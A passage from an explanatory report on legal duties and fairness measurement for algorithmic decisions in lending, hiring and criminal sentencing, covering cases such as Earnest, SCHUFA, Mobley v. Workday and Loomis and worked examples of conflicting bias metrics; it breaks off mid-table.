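The notice would name her short time at her address and her existing debts. This works well for a simple scorecard, which awards fixed points for each fact. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one fact depends on the others, so the lender has to estimate how much each fact contributed. Two reasonable methods can rank the reasons differently. Regulation B makes no exception for such models, and a lender that cannot identify its reasons cannot send a lawful notice.

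If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report, disclose the credit score it used, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. The CFPB's 2026 revision of Regulation B removed disparate impact but kept the duty to give reasons.

Such a notice, like an explanation under the AI Act, covers only one applicant, so it can reveal an error in her file but rarely reveals discrimination.

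### The Earnest settlement

The student-loan company Earnest, which settled with the Massachusetts attorney general in 2025, had used algorithms to make lending decisions since 2014, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025). Its three-stage process included "knockout rules" that automatically rejected some applications.

The attorney general objected most specifically to a variable called the Cohort Default Rate, the average loan default rate at an applicant's college or university. Two graduates might have the same income, debts and payment record, but 12% of borrowers from one's college default and only 4% from the other's. A model that uses the variable can offer the first graduate worse terms because other people from the same college defaulted. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5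 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) reports the allegation that using the variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

The state also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact and had trained them on arbitrary decisions by its own staff. According to the state, one knockout rule rejected applicants because of their immigration status. The state also alleged that the company had sent inaccurate adverse-action notices, so some applicants could not tell what had counted against them.

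Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and to stop using the Cohort Default Rate and the immigration rule. It must also maintain written policies on the lawful use of AI, set up a governance structure to oversee them, and report regularly to the attorney general.

The state relied partly on its consumer-protection law, which forbids unfair and deceptive practices. That approach is close to Jillson's 2021 theory that a biased algorithm can be an unfair practice under federal law. Like the FTC's cases, this one settled before a judge ruled on the theory. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* describes the case as state enforcement at a time when the federal government was doing less.

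### When a credit score is a decision

European applicants get most of their information rights from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that a firm makes solely by automated means and that significantly affect a person. A firm may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The person is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and can usually demand that a human reconsider the case.

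Credit agencies argued that their customers, not they, made the decisions. SCHUFA, a German agency, took this position after a lender received negative information about a woman and refused her a loan. SCHUFA gave the woman her score and described its methods in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. She complained to the data-protection authority in the state of Hesse, which sided with SCHUFA, and then took the authority to court.

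In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that producing a credit score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also said that the argument made by SCHUFA, the credit agency, would leave a gap in the law, because the bank would have to explain a score it generally lacked the information to explain, while the agency that could explain it would have no duty to do so.

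In the case of the refused loan applicant, the work is similarly split between a software company and a bank, but the ruling may not apply to the software company. SCHUFA held people's data and calculated their scores itself. A company that only sells a model for the bank to run on its own computers does not process the applicant's data. The bank would have to explain the score, and would need a contract that obliges the software company to help.

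The judgment also requires any national law that authorises automated scoring to mandate sound statistical methods and measures against discriminatory effects. Its weak point is that the CJEU set no numerical threshold for when a lender "draws strongly" on a score. A bank that gives the score modest weight among several factors may fall outside the ruling, and some banks may claim to do so.

The next case concerned how much a credit agency has to explain. An Austrian mobile-phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It could, for example, tell her how different data would have changed the result. Giving her the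 algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it.

If an agency claims that the answer would reveal trade secrets, it must give the material to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law may not impose a blanket ban on such access. Austria's data-protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade association about the judgment within two weeks.

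The Consumer Credit Directive goes further for the loans it covers. Whenever a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess a consumer, the consumer can ask for an explanation and a review, even if an employee made the final decision. A lender therefore cannot avoid these duties by giving a score less weight.

### Job applicants under EU law

The employment entry in Annex III covers systems used to advertise vacancies, filter applications, evaluate candidates, decide on promotion and dismissal, and monitor workers or allocate tasks to them. Global Workplace Law and Policy's *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI* (2021) welcomed the inclusion of self-employed and platform workers but considered the draft far from sufficient. The final Act improved on the draft by letting member states adopt rules more favourable to workers and by banning, since February 2025, most systems that infer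 people's emotions at work. An employer that scores a job applicant's facial expressions for enthusiasm may therefore break this ban.

From December 2027, an employer will have to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system and, if a rejected applicant asks, explain the system's role. Until then, a rejected applicant depends mainly on the GDPR, whose recitals give online recruitment without human involvement as an example of an automated decision. Under the reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment, a recruitment company's ranking could also count as an automated decision if employers nearly always follow it, though the CJEU has not ruled on such a case.

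Private employers, unlike banks, will not have to assess the impact on fundamental rights before deploying a system, though it is hard to see why refusing someone a job should require less preparation than refusing them a loan.

### Mobley v. Workday

A rejected job applicant in the United States usually receives no reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives her some information if the employer used a background report from an outside agency, and plaintiffs who sued Eightfold, a maker of hiring software, in January 2026 argue that its applicant scores are such reports. Otherwise, federal law does not require employers to give applicants anything like the notice that a lender must send. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) says one possible reason for so few lawsuits is that applicants do not know about the software. Seyfarth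 Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had brought no case of its own over an employer's use of AI even before the president's 2025 order against disparate impact.

In the most important private case, filed in February 2023, Derek Mobley sued the software provider Workday but none of the employers that used its recruitment software. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs at those companies, and none hired him. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour.

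Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Workday argued that it only sold software, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley's disparate-impact claims to proceed. Judge Rita Lin held that a company can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. According to Mobley's complaint, Workday's tools recommended some candidates and rejected others, which is more than mechanically applying an employer's criteria. Lin saw no reason to treat a delegated decision differently because software made it.

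She tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a provider deliberately builds a tool that rejects graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who buy it do not know. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against those employers could succeed only if they knew what the tool did. If the provider could not be liable either, nobody would be liable for the discrimination.

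Workday relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's*, in which the federal appeals court for the region held that individual supervisors were not liable as agents. Lin answered that the court had wanted to protect employees with limited resources, a reason that does not apply to a large company.

The harder objection is that an agent normally acts under the control of the person it represents, but an employer cannot inspect Workday's model or direct how it weighs a CV. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, replies that a right to control is enough, even if the employer seldom uses it. The employer can turn off a feature, change its settings, overrule a result or end the contract. But customers have similar powers over most software, so this reply alone would make almost every software company an agent. Chang therefore also needs to distinguish companies whose products evaluate applicants from those whose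 products only store their details. That distinction is sensible and follows Lin's reasoning.

Chang also argues that the theory can remain valid even as the federal government retreats from disparate impact, because it depends on the statute and the ordinary law of agency. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission removed its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, but that did not change who counts as an employer under Title VII.

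The case has since grown, though no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Lin allows the disparate-impact claims and dismisses those of intentional discrimination |
| May 2025 | She provisionally allows applicants over 40 across the country to join the age claim |
| June 2026 | She allows claims under California law and a further disability claim |
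| September 2026 | The plaintiffs ask to represent classes of applicants over race, sex, age and disability |
| November 2026 | Workday opposes this and asks her to break up the age group |
| 9 March 2027 | Date set for the hearing on both requests |

The June 2026 ruling matters for other providers. Workday had argued that California law could not protect people outside the state who applied for jobs elsewhere. Lin disagreed because the plaintiffs alleged that the company had designed and run its tools from its California headquarters. Lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* noted that under California law an employer's agent can be directly liable even if the employer is not. In their disability claim, the plaintiffs allege that the software picks up signs of illness, such as gaps in employment history.

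More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of them. It names three disputed features. Two companies built them with different training data, and each employer turns them on and configures them separately. The plaintiffs' statements describe the same rejections and silence at the 112 employers that had turned on a feature as at nearly 500 that had not.

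That comparison is Workday's best argument. Rejection is normal in recruitment. Employers using its software received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, according to testimony cited in BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is roughly 13 applications for every offer, so a string of rejections proves little about the software. The plaintiffs need data comparing groups, but according to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that their expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained did not include it. The missing data weaken the age claim but do not show that the tools are fair. If Lin breaks up the group, each applicant would have to sue separately, and few could afford the statistical work.

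### The Illinois and California rules

Two states have clarified employers' duties. Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. A worker does not have to prove intent. Employers must also tell applicants and workers when they use AI for these purposes, which removes one obstacle to a lawsuit. The law does not require them to explain an individual rejection.

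California's civil-rights regulator instead applied the state's existing employment-discrimination law to automated decision systems, through regulations in force since 1 October 2025. The regulations define an agent to include a company that screens applicants for an employer, even through software, which puts in writing much of what Lin inferred from the federal statutes. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. In a dispute, a court can consider whether the company tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and what it did about the results. The regulations do not require testing, although New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools.

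These regulations do not require employers to notify each applicant. Separate rules from California's privacy regulator will require this from 1 January 2027 for larger businesses that let software make hiring decisions without meaningful human involvement. Applicants will also be able to ask how the system reached its result.

After the June 2026 ruling, California's law may also protect applicants in states without such rules if the provider runs its software from California. Texas law, for example, could permit an employer to use a tool for which the provider is liable in San Francisco.

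### Risk scores for police and courts

In the 2021 proposal, Annex III's entry for law enforcement included tools that police and similar authorities use to assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending. Its entry for the administration of justice covered systems that help a judge to research and interpret facts and law, and to apply the law to a case. Prison and probation services count as law-enforcement authorities because they carry out criminal penalties, so a risk score in a probation report would probably have been high-risk under the first entry. It might also have been high-risk under the second if a judge used it in sentencing.

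The final Act is stricter and, since February 2025, has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely by profiling that person or assessing their personality traits. Other tools that assess the risk of reoffending remain high-risk. The two categories are hard to separate, because almost everything in a risk score is information about the person. A recital describes the banned practice as predicting crime from facts such as nationality or debt, without a reasonable suspicion based on verifiable facts and without human assessment. A score for a convicted offender that a judge weighs with other evidence probably falls outside the ban.

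In criminal justice, a separate EU directive on police data applies instead of the GDPR. It has a similar restriction on automated decisions and also forbids profiling that leads to discrimination on grounds such as ethnic origin. Enforcement is less certain against public bodies than against companies. Each member state decides whether the AI Act's fines can apply to public bodies, and supervision must not interfere with judges' independence.

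### State v. Loomis

COMPAS, a commercial tool developed by Northpointe (now equivant), estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending from criminal records and an interview. In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores, which rated him high-risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

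Loomis argued that using the score to sentence him violated his right to due process. He could not check its accuracy because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret. The score described groups of offenders, although he was entitled to an individual sentence. It also took his sex into account.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin unanimously upheld the sentence. It noted that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score, though not how the tool weighed them. It accepted the use of sex as an input because this made the predictions more accurate. The EU's highest court had rejected the same justification for insurance premiums in *Test-Achats*. The Wisconsin court also found that the judge had other reasons for the sentence, a point equivant emphasises in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*.

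The court did set limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the determining factor in whether the offender can live safely in the community. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reports that warnings must accompany the scores. They have to explain that:

- the company keeps the method secret;
- the scores rely on data about groups;
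- nobody had checked the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- some studies had questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- its makers designed it for decisions by the prison service after sentencing.

These warnings give a judge reasons to doubt a score but don't show how much to discount it. If the tool overrates one group by 2%, the judge might reasonably keep using it, but at 20% the score could be seriously misleading. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wanted trial judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. Doing so would have exposed how little they knew about it, since even her own court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief.

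Loomis's claim was about due process. To show racial discrimination under the Constitution, he would have had to prove intent, which is hard to do when the score does not use race. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his case in 2017.

### COMPAS under the 2021 texts

Jillson's guidance would have changed almost nothing for Loomis. The FTC has no authority over a court, so it could have acted only against Northpointe, the company that sold the tool. If Northpointe had promised Wisconsin, its customer, an unbiased score without adequate evidence, the FTC could have treated the promise as deceptive. An FTC order could have stopped the advertising but could not have reopened anyone's sentence.

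The European proposal would have changed more had it applied in Wisconsin. The provider would have had to test the system before selling it, using data suited to the place where customers would use the system, which directly addresses the missing Wisconsin study. The system's instructions would have had to report its performance for the groups concerned, so the judge might have received error rates instead of a general warning about minorities.

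The proposal's rule on changes of purpose could also have given the state a provider's duties. If Northpointe had supplied COMPAS only for choosing rehabilitation programmes and Wisconsin had used it in sentencing, the state itself might have had to check and document the tool for that use. Northpointe could have spared the state these duties by including sentencing in the intended purpose, but then its own tests would have had to cover that use.

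Trade secrecy would have remained a problem for Loomis. Under the proposal, authorities could inspect the provider's documents and, if necessary, its source code, but had to keep them confidential. Loomis would have had no right to see them or receive an explanation. The final Act would give him a right to an explanation of the score's role, subject to exceptions in other laws, and would require the public body to assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights before using it. Neither version would have prevented a judge from considering a score from a high-risk system that met the requirements.

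### The three uses compared

The table gives the position in December 2026, with the AI Act's high-risk duties still a year away.

| Use | Law that reaches the deployer | What the deployer must tell the person | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, US | ECOA, Fair Credit Reporting Act, state law | Specific reasons for refusal, at once or on request | Reasons do not show how the model treats her group |
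| Lending, EU | GDPR, Consumer Credit Directive, equality directives; AI Act from December 2027 | An explanation of the automated assessment, on request | She has no right to data about other applicants |
| Hiring, US | Title VII and related acts, state law | Usually nothing under federal law; in Illinois, that it uses AI | Many applicants never learn that software scored them |
| Hiring, EU | GDPR, equality directives; AI Act from December 2027 | The logic of fully automated decisions; from December 2027, also that it uses a high-risk system and, on request, the system's role | Private employers need not assess the effect on fundamental rights |
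| Justice, US | The Constitution, and Title VI for bodies with federal grants | In Wisconsin, the score and the required warnings, in the sentencing report | The FTC can reach only the provider, and the method can stay secret |
| Justice, EU | Police-data directive and the AI Act's ban on some crime prediction; high-risk duties from December 2027 | From December 2027, the system's role in the decision, on request and with exceptions | Member states may spare public bodies from fines |

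## Testing for bias: which measure and whose data

Jillson told firms in 2021 to test their algorithms for discriminatory outcomes, and the Commission's proposal required providers to examine their data for possible biases, but neither specified how to measure bias. According to *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026), the AI Act and the Digital Omnibus still don't, which leaves the choice to providers, standards bodies and whoever interprets EU discrimination law.

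The choice of measure matters because a model can pass one reasonable test for bias and fail another. The tester also has to know which group each applicant belongs to, and the law often restricts that information.

### The main measures

The common measures of bias start from the same counts. In each group, some applicants would repay a loan and some would not, and the model approves or refuses each of them. A true positive is an approved applicant who would repay, and a false positive is an approved applicant who would not.

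| Measure | Formula for one group | What it means if the groups are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Approved ÷ all applicants | Both groups get loans equally often |
| True-positive rate | Approved who would repay ÷ all who would repay | Good borrowers have the same chance of a loan |
| False-positive rate | Approved who would not repay ÷ all who would not repay | Bad borrowers have the same chance of a loan |
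| Predictive value | Approved who would repay ÷ all approved | An approval is equally reliable in both groups |

The selection-rate ratio divides the lower selection rate by the higher one. Computer scientists call equal selection rates "demographic parity" or "statistical parity". They call equal true- and false-positive rates "equalised odds".

### A loan model that passes one test and fails two

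Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups. In group A, 600 applicants would repay, and in group B, 400 would. In both groups, the bank's model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay: approved | 480 of 600 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Would not repay: approved | 80 of 400 (20%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |
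| All applicants: approved | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 440 of 1,000 (44%) |
| Approved applicants who would repay | 480 of 560 (86%) | 320 of 440 (73%) |

The error rates are equal, so a good borrower has the same chance of a loan in either group. But the selection-rate ratio is 44/56 = 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold. Predictive value also differs. About 27% of approved applicants in group B would default, against 14% in group A, which some people would read as a sign that the bank is more lenient towards group B.

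The bank might try to fix these failures by giving group B its own cut-off. The figures below are plausible for such a model. Group A's figures stay at 560 approvals, 80%, 20% and 86%.

| Aim for group B | Approved | Selection-rate ratio | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 440 | 0.79 | 80% | 20% | 73% |
| Equal predictive value | 280 | 0.50 | 60% | 7% | 86% |
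| Equal selection rates | 560 | 1.00 | 90% | 33% | 64% |

With the stricter cut-off, an approval is equally reliable in both groups, but the bank refuses 40% of the good borrowers in group B and 20% of those in group A. With the looser cut-off, both groups get the same number of loans, but more than a third of group B's loans would go bad, which harms the borrowers as well as the bank. Either change would also treat applicants differently because of their group, which could itself be unlawful discrimination.

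### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, proposed a fifth measure for use in European discrimination cases. It starts from a simple subtraction:

disparity = the group's share of all refusals − its share of all approvals

In the loan example, group B receives 560 of the 1,000 refusals and 440 of the 1,000 approvals, so the disparity is 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12. For the conditional version, the tester makes the same comparison within sets of applicants who are alike in some relevant way, such as income. The tester can then average the results into a single figure, weighting each set by its size.

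Suppose the 2,000 applicants divide by income like this:

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | B's share of approvals | B's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 455 of 650 | 245 of 350 | 35% | 35% |
| Lower income | 105 of 350 | 195 of 650 | 65% | 65% |

The totals are still 560 and 440, but there is no disparity within any income band. The bank can argue that income explains the gap. That argument depends on income being a legitimate reason to divide the applicants. If the bank had divided them by postcode in a segregated city, the same arithmetic could have made postcode look harmless even though it was a proxy for ethnic origin.

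### Why the measures conflict

The conflict in the loan example comes from the different repayment rates, 60% and 40%, not from a badly built model. Researchers call these rates base rates.

Take selection rates first. If *p* is the share of a group that would repay, the group's selection rate is

*p* × true-positive rate + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate

When both groups have the same error rates, the gap between their selection rates equals the difference in their repayment rates, *p*, multiplied by the difference between the true- and false-positive rates. Here the gap is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points (56% versus 44%). It disappears only if the groups repay equally often, or if the model approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate, which would make it useless for predicting repayment.

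Predictive value obeys a similar constraint. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived it from the definitions alone. Written with the true-positive rate, it is

false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − predictive value)/predictive value × true-positive rate

For group A, this gives a false-positive rate of 1.5 × 0.167 × 0.8 = 0.20. For group B, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 0.667, so to have the same predictive value and true-positive rate as group A, it would need a false-positive rate of 0.667 × 0.167 × 0.8 = 0.09. When base rates differ, a model with equal predictive value must therefore have unequal false-positive rates or unequal false-negative rates.

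Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for models that give a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration: among people in either group who get a score of 70%, about 70% turn out positive (here, they repay).
- Balance for the positive class: people who would repay get the same average score in both groups.
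- Balance for the negative class: people who would not repay get the same average score in both groups.

They showed that a method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. *Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2022) gives a short proof. Let *x* be the average score of people who would not repay and *y* the average score of those who would, with each average the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*, so *p* = (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*, or *p*(1 + *x* − *y*) = *x*. Two different values of *p* can both satisfy this only if *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction.

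Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can come close to meeting all three conditions only when prediction is close to perfect or base rates are close to equal, so aiming for rough equality does not avoid the problem. The same limit applies if a loan officer replaces the model, because the proof does not depend on how the scores are produced.

Still, a firm cannot use these theorems to excuse every disparity. They make some gap unavoidable, but its size depends on the base rates. If 60% of one group and 58% of the other would repay, the example's equal error rates would produce selection rates only 1.2 points apart. If a model has higher error rates for a small group because the provider had little data on that group, better data may improve every measure at once.

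### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known real example of this conflict is the dispute over COMPAS, the risk score that the judge saw in *Loomis*. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what the defendants did over the next two years, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which made the tool, denied this.

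Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants whom the tool had scored in 2013 and 2014. In this setting a "positive" is someone who reoffends, so a false positive is a person whom COMPAS wrongly rated as high-risk. ProPublica counted scores above 4 out of 10 as high, which gives these figures:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
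| Did not reoffend, but had a high score | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but had a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Had a high score and reoffended (predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high score. Northpointe relied on the last row, where the two groups have similar figures. Other researchers found that the scores were also well calibrated. Both sides had their figures right. Chouldechova showed that the conflict was unavoidable because, with base rates of 51% and 39%, any cut-off that gave equal predictive value would give unequal error rates. Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off was too low and preferred 7, but a considerable imbalance remained at that cut-off.

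Chouldechova also calculated how unequal error rates could affect prison sentences. If everyone with a high score received the same extra time, the average difference in sentence between two groups of people who would not reoffend would be that extra time multiplied by the gap in their false-positive rates. If a high score added a year, Black defendants who would not reoffend would spend about two and a half months longer in prison, on average, than white defendants who would not.

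A judge who wants to know what a high score means has reason to care about predictive value, but a defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about the false-positive rate. When the score can lengthen a prison sentence, there is a stronger case for ProPublica's measure, the false-positive rate, because it shows how often people risk extra punishment for crimes they were never going to commit. A false positive does much less harm when a high score leads to help, such as a place on a treatment programme.

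Every row in the table also depends on the record of who reoffended. Kleinberg and colleagues describe recidivism in such tools as future arrest. If police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51% and 39% reflects policing, and some high scores counted as correct are wrong.

### Matching the measures to legal tests

No statute or directive adopts one of these measures, but some fit particular stages of a discrimination case better than others.

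| Measure | Where it fits best | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio | Showing a disparate impact or a particular disadvantage | Ignores whether the groups differ in the outcome |
| Equal error rates | Attacking the firm's justification | Needs reliable outcomes, including for people the firm refused |
| Predictive value, calibration | Defending the model as an accurate guide | Can coexist with many more wrongful refusals in one group |
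| Conditional demographic disparity | Showing a disadvantage that a legitimate factor does not explain | Depends on which factors the court accepts |

Wachter and colleagues made the most developed attempt to design a fairness measure that fits EU law. They found most existing work on automated fairness incompatible with how European courts decide cases, since the courts look at the particular circumstances and do not use fixed thresholds. Their measure follows what they call the Court of Justice's "gold standard" for statistical evidence. In *Seymour-Smith*, the Court said the best approach was to compare the proportions of men who could and could not meet the condition at issue with the same proportions for women.

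They offered conditional demographic disparity as a baseline that firms could report in every case, and left the judge to decide whether a gap was large enough to matter and whether the firm had justified it. This division of labour is sensible and would spare claimants an argument over statistics at the start of each case. But in the income example, the bank's disparity is either 0.12 or zero depending on whether the judge lets it divide applicants by income, so the main legal argument would be over that choice.

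Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, tried the measure on three standard data sets: the COMPAS records, one on adults' incomes and one on law students. They trained classifiers with a constraint that favoured equal selection rates, then examined the results with and without conditioning. The constraint worked differently on each data set. They concluded that whether a model is legally fair depends on the case and on the justification the firm can offer. This agrees with Wachter and colleagues but gives developers little guidance on what to aim for.

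Zehlike and colleagues accepted that a model cannot meet all three conditions in Kleinberg's theorem at once, and built a method for partly meeting each. The developer gives each condition a weight, and the method adjusts each group's scores to match. For small loans, they suggest a weight of 0.5 for calibration, 0.35 for equal treatment of people who would repay, and 0.15 for equal treatment of people who would not, because a wrongful refusal does more harm than a default. For large loans with little collateral, where a default could ruin the borrower, they would put more weight on equal treatment of people who would not repay.

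Zehlike and colleagues argue that the law cannot demand the impossible, so a bank that has to leave one measure unequal to satisfy another should be able to justify the remaining disadvantage as proportionate. This argument is partly persuasive, and it gives a bank a way to record why it chose one balance over another. But the bank still has to choose the weights, and they point out that the AI Act does not set out how to trade one risk against another. The method also adjusts an applicant's score according to her group, so an American lender could hardly use it, and a European one would have to show that the adjustment was not direct discrimination. It also inherits any bias in the outcome records.

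*Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) points out that a court may find discrimination even where a system meets a fairness measure, and may accept a disadvantage that the firm can justify. It concludes that the measures are useful for finding risks but not for settling whether a practice is lawful. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that the AI Act does not specify which biases in data lead to discriminatory models, or what evidence shows that a firm has looked hard enough for them.

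*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) proposes to fill the gap with a standard based on quantified definitions of fairness. Requiring a single measure would make firms easier to compare, but after COMPAS it is hard to see which one could be imposed on lenders, employers and courts alike. New York City chose the comparison of selection rates for its audits of hiring tools, but *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) warns that a tool can pass such an audit while other forms of discrimination persist.

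The same work describes a problem for employers that combine products. One company's software may be designed to rank CVs with equal selection rates, while another's is designed to score video interviews with equal error rates. Each company can say that its part is fair, but the combined process may meet neither standard, and the employer may be unable to inspect either part. Such an employer would do better to measure the final decisions itself.

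### American lenders and applicants' race

To use any of these measures, a tester must know or estimate which group each person belongs to. American law makes this difficult for most loans, because Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The theory is that a lender cannot discriminate on the basis of a fact it does not know. That made sense when a loan officer read each application, but the rule offers weaker protection against a model that can infer much of the same information from an address.

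The rule has two main exceptions. Most mortgage lenders must ask applicants about race, ethnicity and sex and report the answers to the government, so researchers and regulators can compare approval rates. For other loans, a lender may ask to test its own compliance with ECOA, but it must tell applicants that they do not have to answer, so the answers may come from an unrepresentative minority.

So lenders and regulators usually estimate race instead. The common method combines a person's surname with the census figures for the neighbourhood. Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, and that a Black American is twice as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is

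(0.6 × 2) ÷ (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.75

If an applicant has an estimated 75% chance of being Black and a 25% chance of being white, the tester counts her as 0.75 of a Black applicant and 0.25 of a white one instead of labeling her Black. Over thousands of applicants, many of the errors cancel out. The CFPB used this method in 2013 when it accused the car lender Ally of charging minority borrowers more, and the industry attacked the method as unreliable.

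The criticism has some merit, because the method is least accurate for people who live in neighbourhoods where few others share their race. These people may also differ in income from the rest of their group. Since the estimates depend on address, a lender using them can also mistake the effect of living in a poor district for an effect of race, or the reverse. A lender can use the estimates to spot a possible problem, but they are a poor basis for a precise ratio, especially one close to a legal threshold.

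An American employer has an easier task, because it can ask applicants for their race and sex on a voluntary form that it keeps separate from the application. But the software's maker may never see those forms, and the data may leave out a trait that later matters, as Workday says happened with age.

For a car lender, Jillson's advice to test for racial discrimination therefore meant using estimates or volunteers' answers, a difficulty she did not mention. The CFPB's removal of disparate impact from Regulation B has since weakened the federal reason to test, though a lender in a state such as Massachusetts still has reason to do so.

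### Article 10(5) of the EU proposal

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally forbids firms to process "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and trade-union membership, unless an exception applies. Age and gender are not on the list, as Ruohonen (2024) notes in *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations*. A bank or employer can therefore test for bias by sex or age under the GDPR's ordinary rules, but testing by ethnic origin is harder because it requires an exception.

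Firms cannot always rely on consent to collect sensitive data. Ruohonen points out that data-protection regulators do not regard a job applicant's consent as freely given, because the employer has too much power over the applicant. The American method of estimating race from names and addresses would probably need an exception as well, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that information which indirectly reveals a sensitive trait also counts as sensitive.

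Article 10(5) of the Commission's 2021 proposal allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data as far as this was strictly necessary to monitor, detect and correct bias, with safeguards such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. This permission did not extend to deployers. In the loan case, the bank could not have relied on it to use data on its applicants' ethnic origin, and the software company, which could have, had no applicants to ask.

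The 2024 Act kept the exception for providers and tightened it. The provider had to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse of the data, and the provider protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people can reach the data, and the provider documents their access.
- The provider does not pass the data to anyone else.
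- It deletes them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed them.

Ruohonen concludes that a provider can lawfully correct ethnic bias in a hiring system under these rules, but sees practical problems. Many companies keep retraining their models after launch, and a provider that has deleted its data cannot run the same test on the next version. The ban on sharing the data also prevents providers from sending it to outside bias specialists.

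### Whether deployers may now use the exception

According to the Council of the EU, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to open the exception to providers and deployers of all AI systems. In a joint opinion of January 2026, summarised by the National Law Review, the EU's data-protection authorities asked lawmakers to allow such processing only where strictly necessary and to limit its scope clearly. The final text extends the exception but largely follows that advice, keeping the word "strictly" and applying all six conditions to everyone.

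| | 2021 proposal | 2024 Act | Digital Omnibus |
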